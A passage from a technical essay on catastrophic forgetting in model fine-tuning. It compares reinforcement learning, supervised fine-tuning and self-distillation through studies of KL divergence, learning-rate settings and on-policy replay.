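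*RL's Razor* proves that, under idealised conditions, reinforcement learning reaches exactly the solution closest to the original model, though the usual update only gets near it. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion for a simple classifier, which forgets when trained on correct examples because they also teach it a particular style of answer.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested their explanation on a small network trained to tell whether a handwritten digit is odd or even. Any even digit counted as a right answer for an even image, so many sets of labels were correct. The network's KL divergence from its starting point on the digit task accounted for 96% of the variation in how much it forgot about recognising clothing. Reinforcement learning forgot less than training on arbitrary correct labels. But training on the fixed labels that required the smallest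 change, which the researchers could calculate, preserved more than reinforcement learning did.

A fixed set of examples can therefore beat on-policy training if it suits the model. But the best labels depended on the starting network, so they did not form a fixed corpus.

For language models, KL divergence predicted forgetting less closely, explaining 71% of the variation. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 across their smaller models, though pooling tasks with very different scales of divergence may have weakened it. But in one case, a Llama model that learned MMLU from outside answers moved farther from its starting point than one that learned from its own initial answers, yet forgot less, so distance from the starting model can't be the whole explanation. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning preserved more of a 3-billion-parameter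 model's internal circuits but taught it the new task more slowly.

*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes much of the forgetting to tokens to which the model gives low probability while giving high probability to a different one. Such tokens are common in fixed examples and rare in the model's own answers. If the model gives the required token 1% and another 98%, the updates to their scores are proportional to +0.99 and −0.98, close to the largest possible. Leaving such tokens out of the loss almost eliminated forgetting on the paper's benchmarks, with the examples otherwise unchanged.

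### Disagreement over the learning rate

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) argue in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* that much of the reported forgetting came from poorly chosen training settings. They repeated the case where Chen and colleagues saw the most forgetting, Llama 3.1 8B learning MMLU. With different settings, supervised fine-tuning matched GRPO on the new task and caused essentially no loss elsewhere. In a tool-use task for Qwen2.5-7B, a lower learning rate and smaller batches lowered the score on the new task by 1.03 points but preserved 9.27 points on the others.

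They also compared supervised fine-tuning with self-distillation fine-tuning, a form of on-policy distillation in which the teacher is a slowly updated copy of the model that is shown an example answer. For each method, they chose the settings that gave the highest sum of new gains and retained abilities. The table shows the results in percentage points.

| New task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: drop | Self-distillation: gain | Self-distillation: drop |
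|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 | 2.7 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| US bar exam | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

Self-distillation and supervised fine-tuning are about equal on chemistry and tool use, but self-distillation remains clearly better on the bar exam, gaining 18.5 points compared with 7.3 for supervised fine-tuning when the permitted drop is 3 points. Self-distillation also worked across a wider range of learning rates, but like supervised fine-tuning, it could cause severe forgetting when the researchers chose settings only for the new task.

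This reply weakens but does not remove the evidence against fixed examples. Chen and colleagues tried a lower learning rate, but the model then fell short on the new task, even after more passes through the data. Shenfeld and colleagues compared the best results from dozens of settings in a smaller model and still found an advantage for reinforcement learning. A lower rate can also do more harm in short training runs. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports that after one pass of fine-tuning on reasoning examples, Qwen3-14B-Base's instruction-following score fell from 64.2% to 54.3% at the higher rate and to 40.5% at a fifth of that rate. Joshi and colleagues mostly tested self-distillation, not reinforcement learning, so their results do not settle how large the remaining advantage is.

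### How much applies to a web-scale corpus

None of these experiments used a web-scale corpus, and two differences limit how well their results apply to language models. The passive Atari agent learned from one player at a time, who rarely tried the alternatives, whereas a web corpus has many authors. Also, an agent that always takes its highest-rated action will keep making the same mistake if it overrates one action. By contrast, if a language model samples a token 0.2% of the time instead of 0.1%, the error appears in only one more output in a thousand.

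Chen and colleagues' forgetting experiments used about 10,000 to 13,000 examples of one task. The loss identity predicts that training will move a model towards those examples, and nothing in them preserves abilities the task doesn't use. Pretraining mixes examples of many abilities throughout, so the model keeps practising most of what it has learned. Chen and colleagues suggest that an agent's own data are safer to learn from than "content on the internet", but they did not test this by training on web text.

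Even if we accept this defence, fixed data don't make a model stable in every sense. The guarantee covers only average loss on the corpus, and the Atari and walker experiments show that performance in use can collapse while the training error looks fine. A large corpus leaves fewer situations uncovered, but it can't contain every mistake a future model will make.

The forgetting results also matter after pretraining. Updating a finished model on a small fixed dataset can cause more forgetting than training it on its own checked answers, particularly if the learning rate is badly chosen. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) combines the two kinds of data. During training on a new task, the latest model answers some questions from earlier tasks, and the answers that earn a high reward are added to the new examples. This reduced forgetting, but replaying the model's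 low-scoring answers was worse than replaying the original fixed ones.
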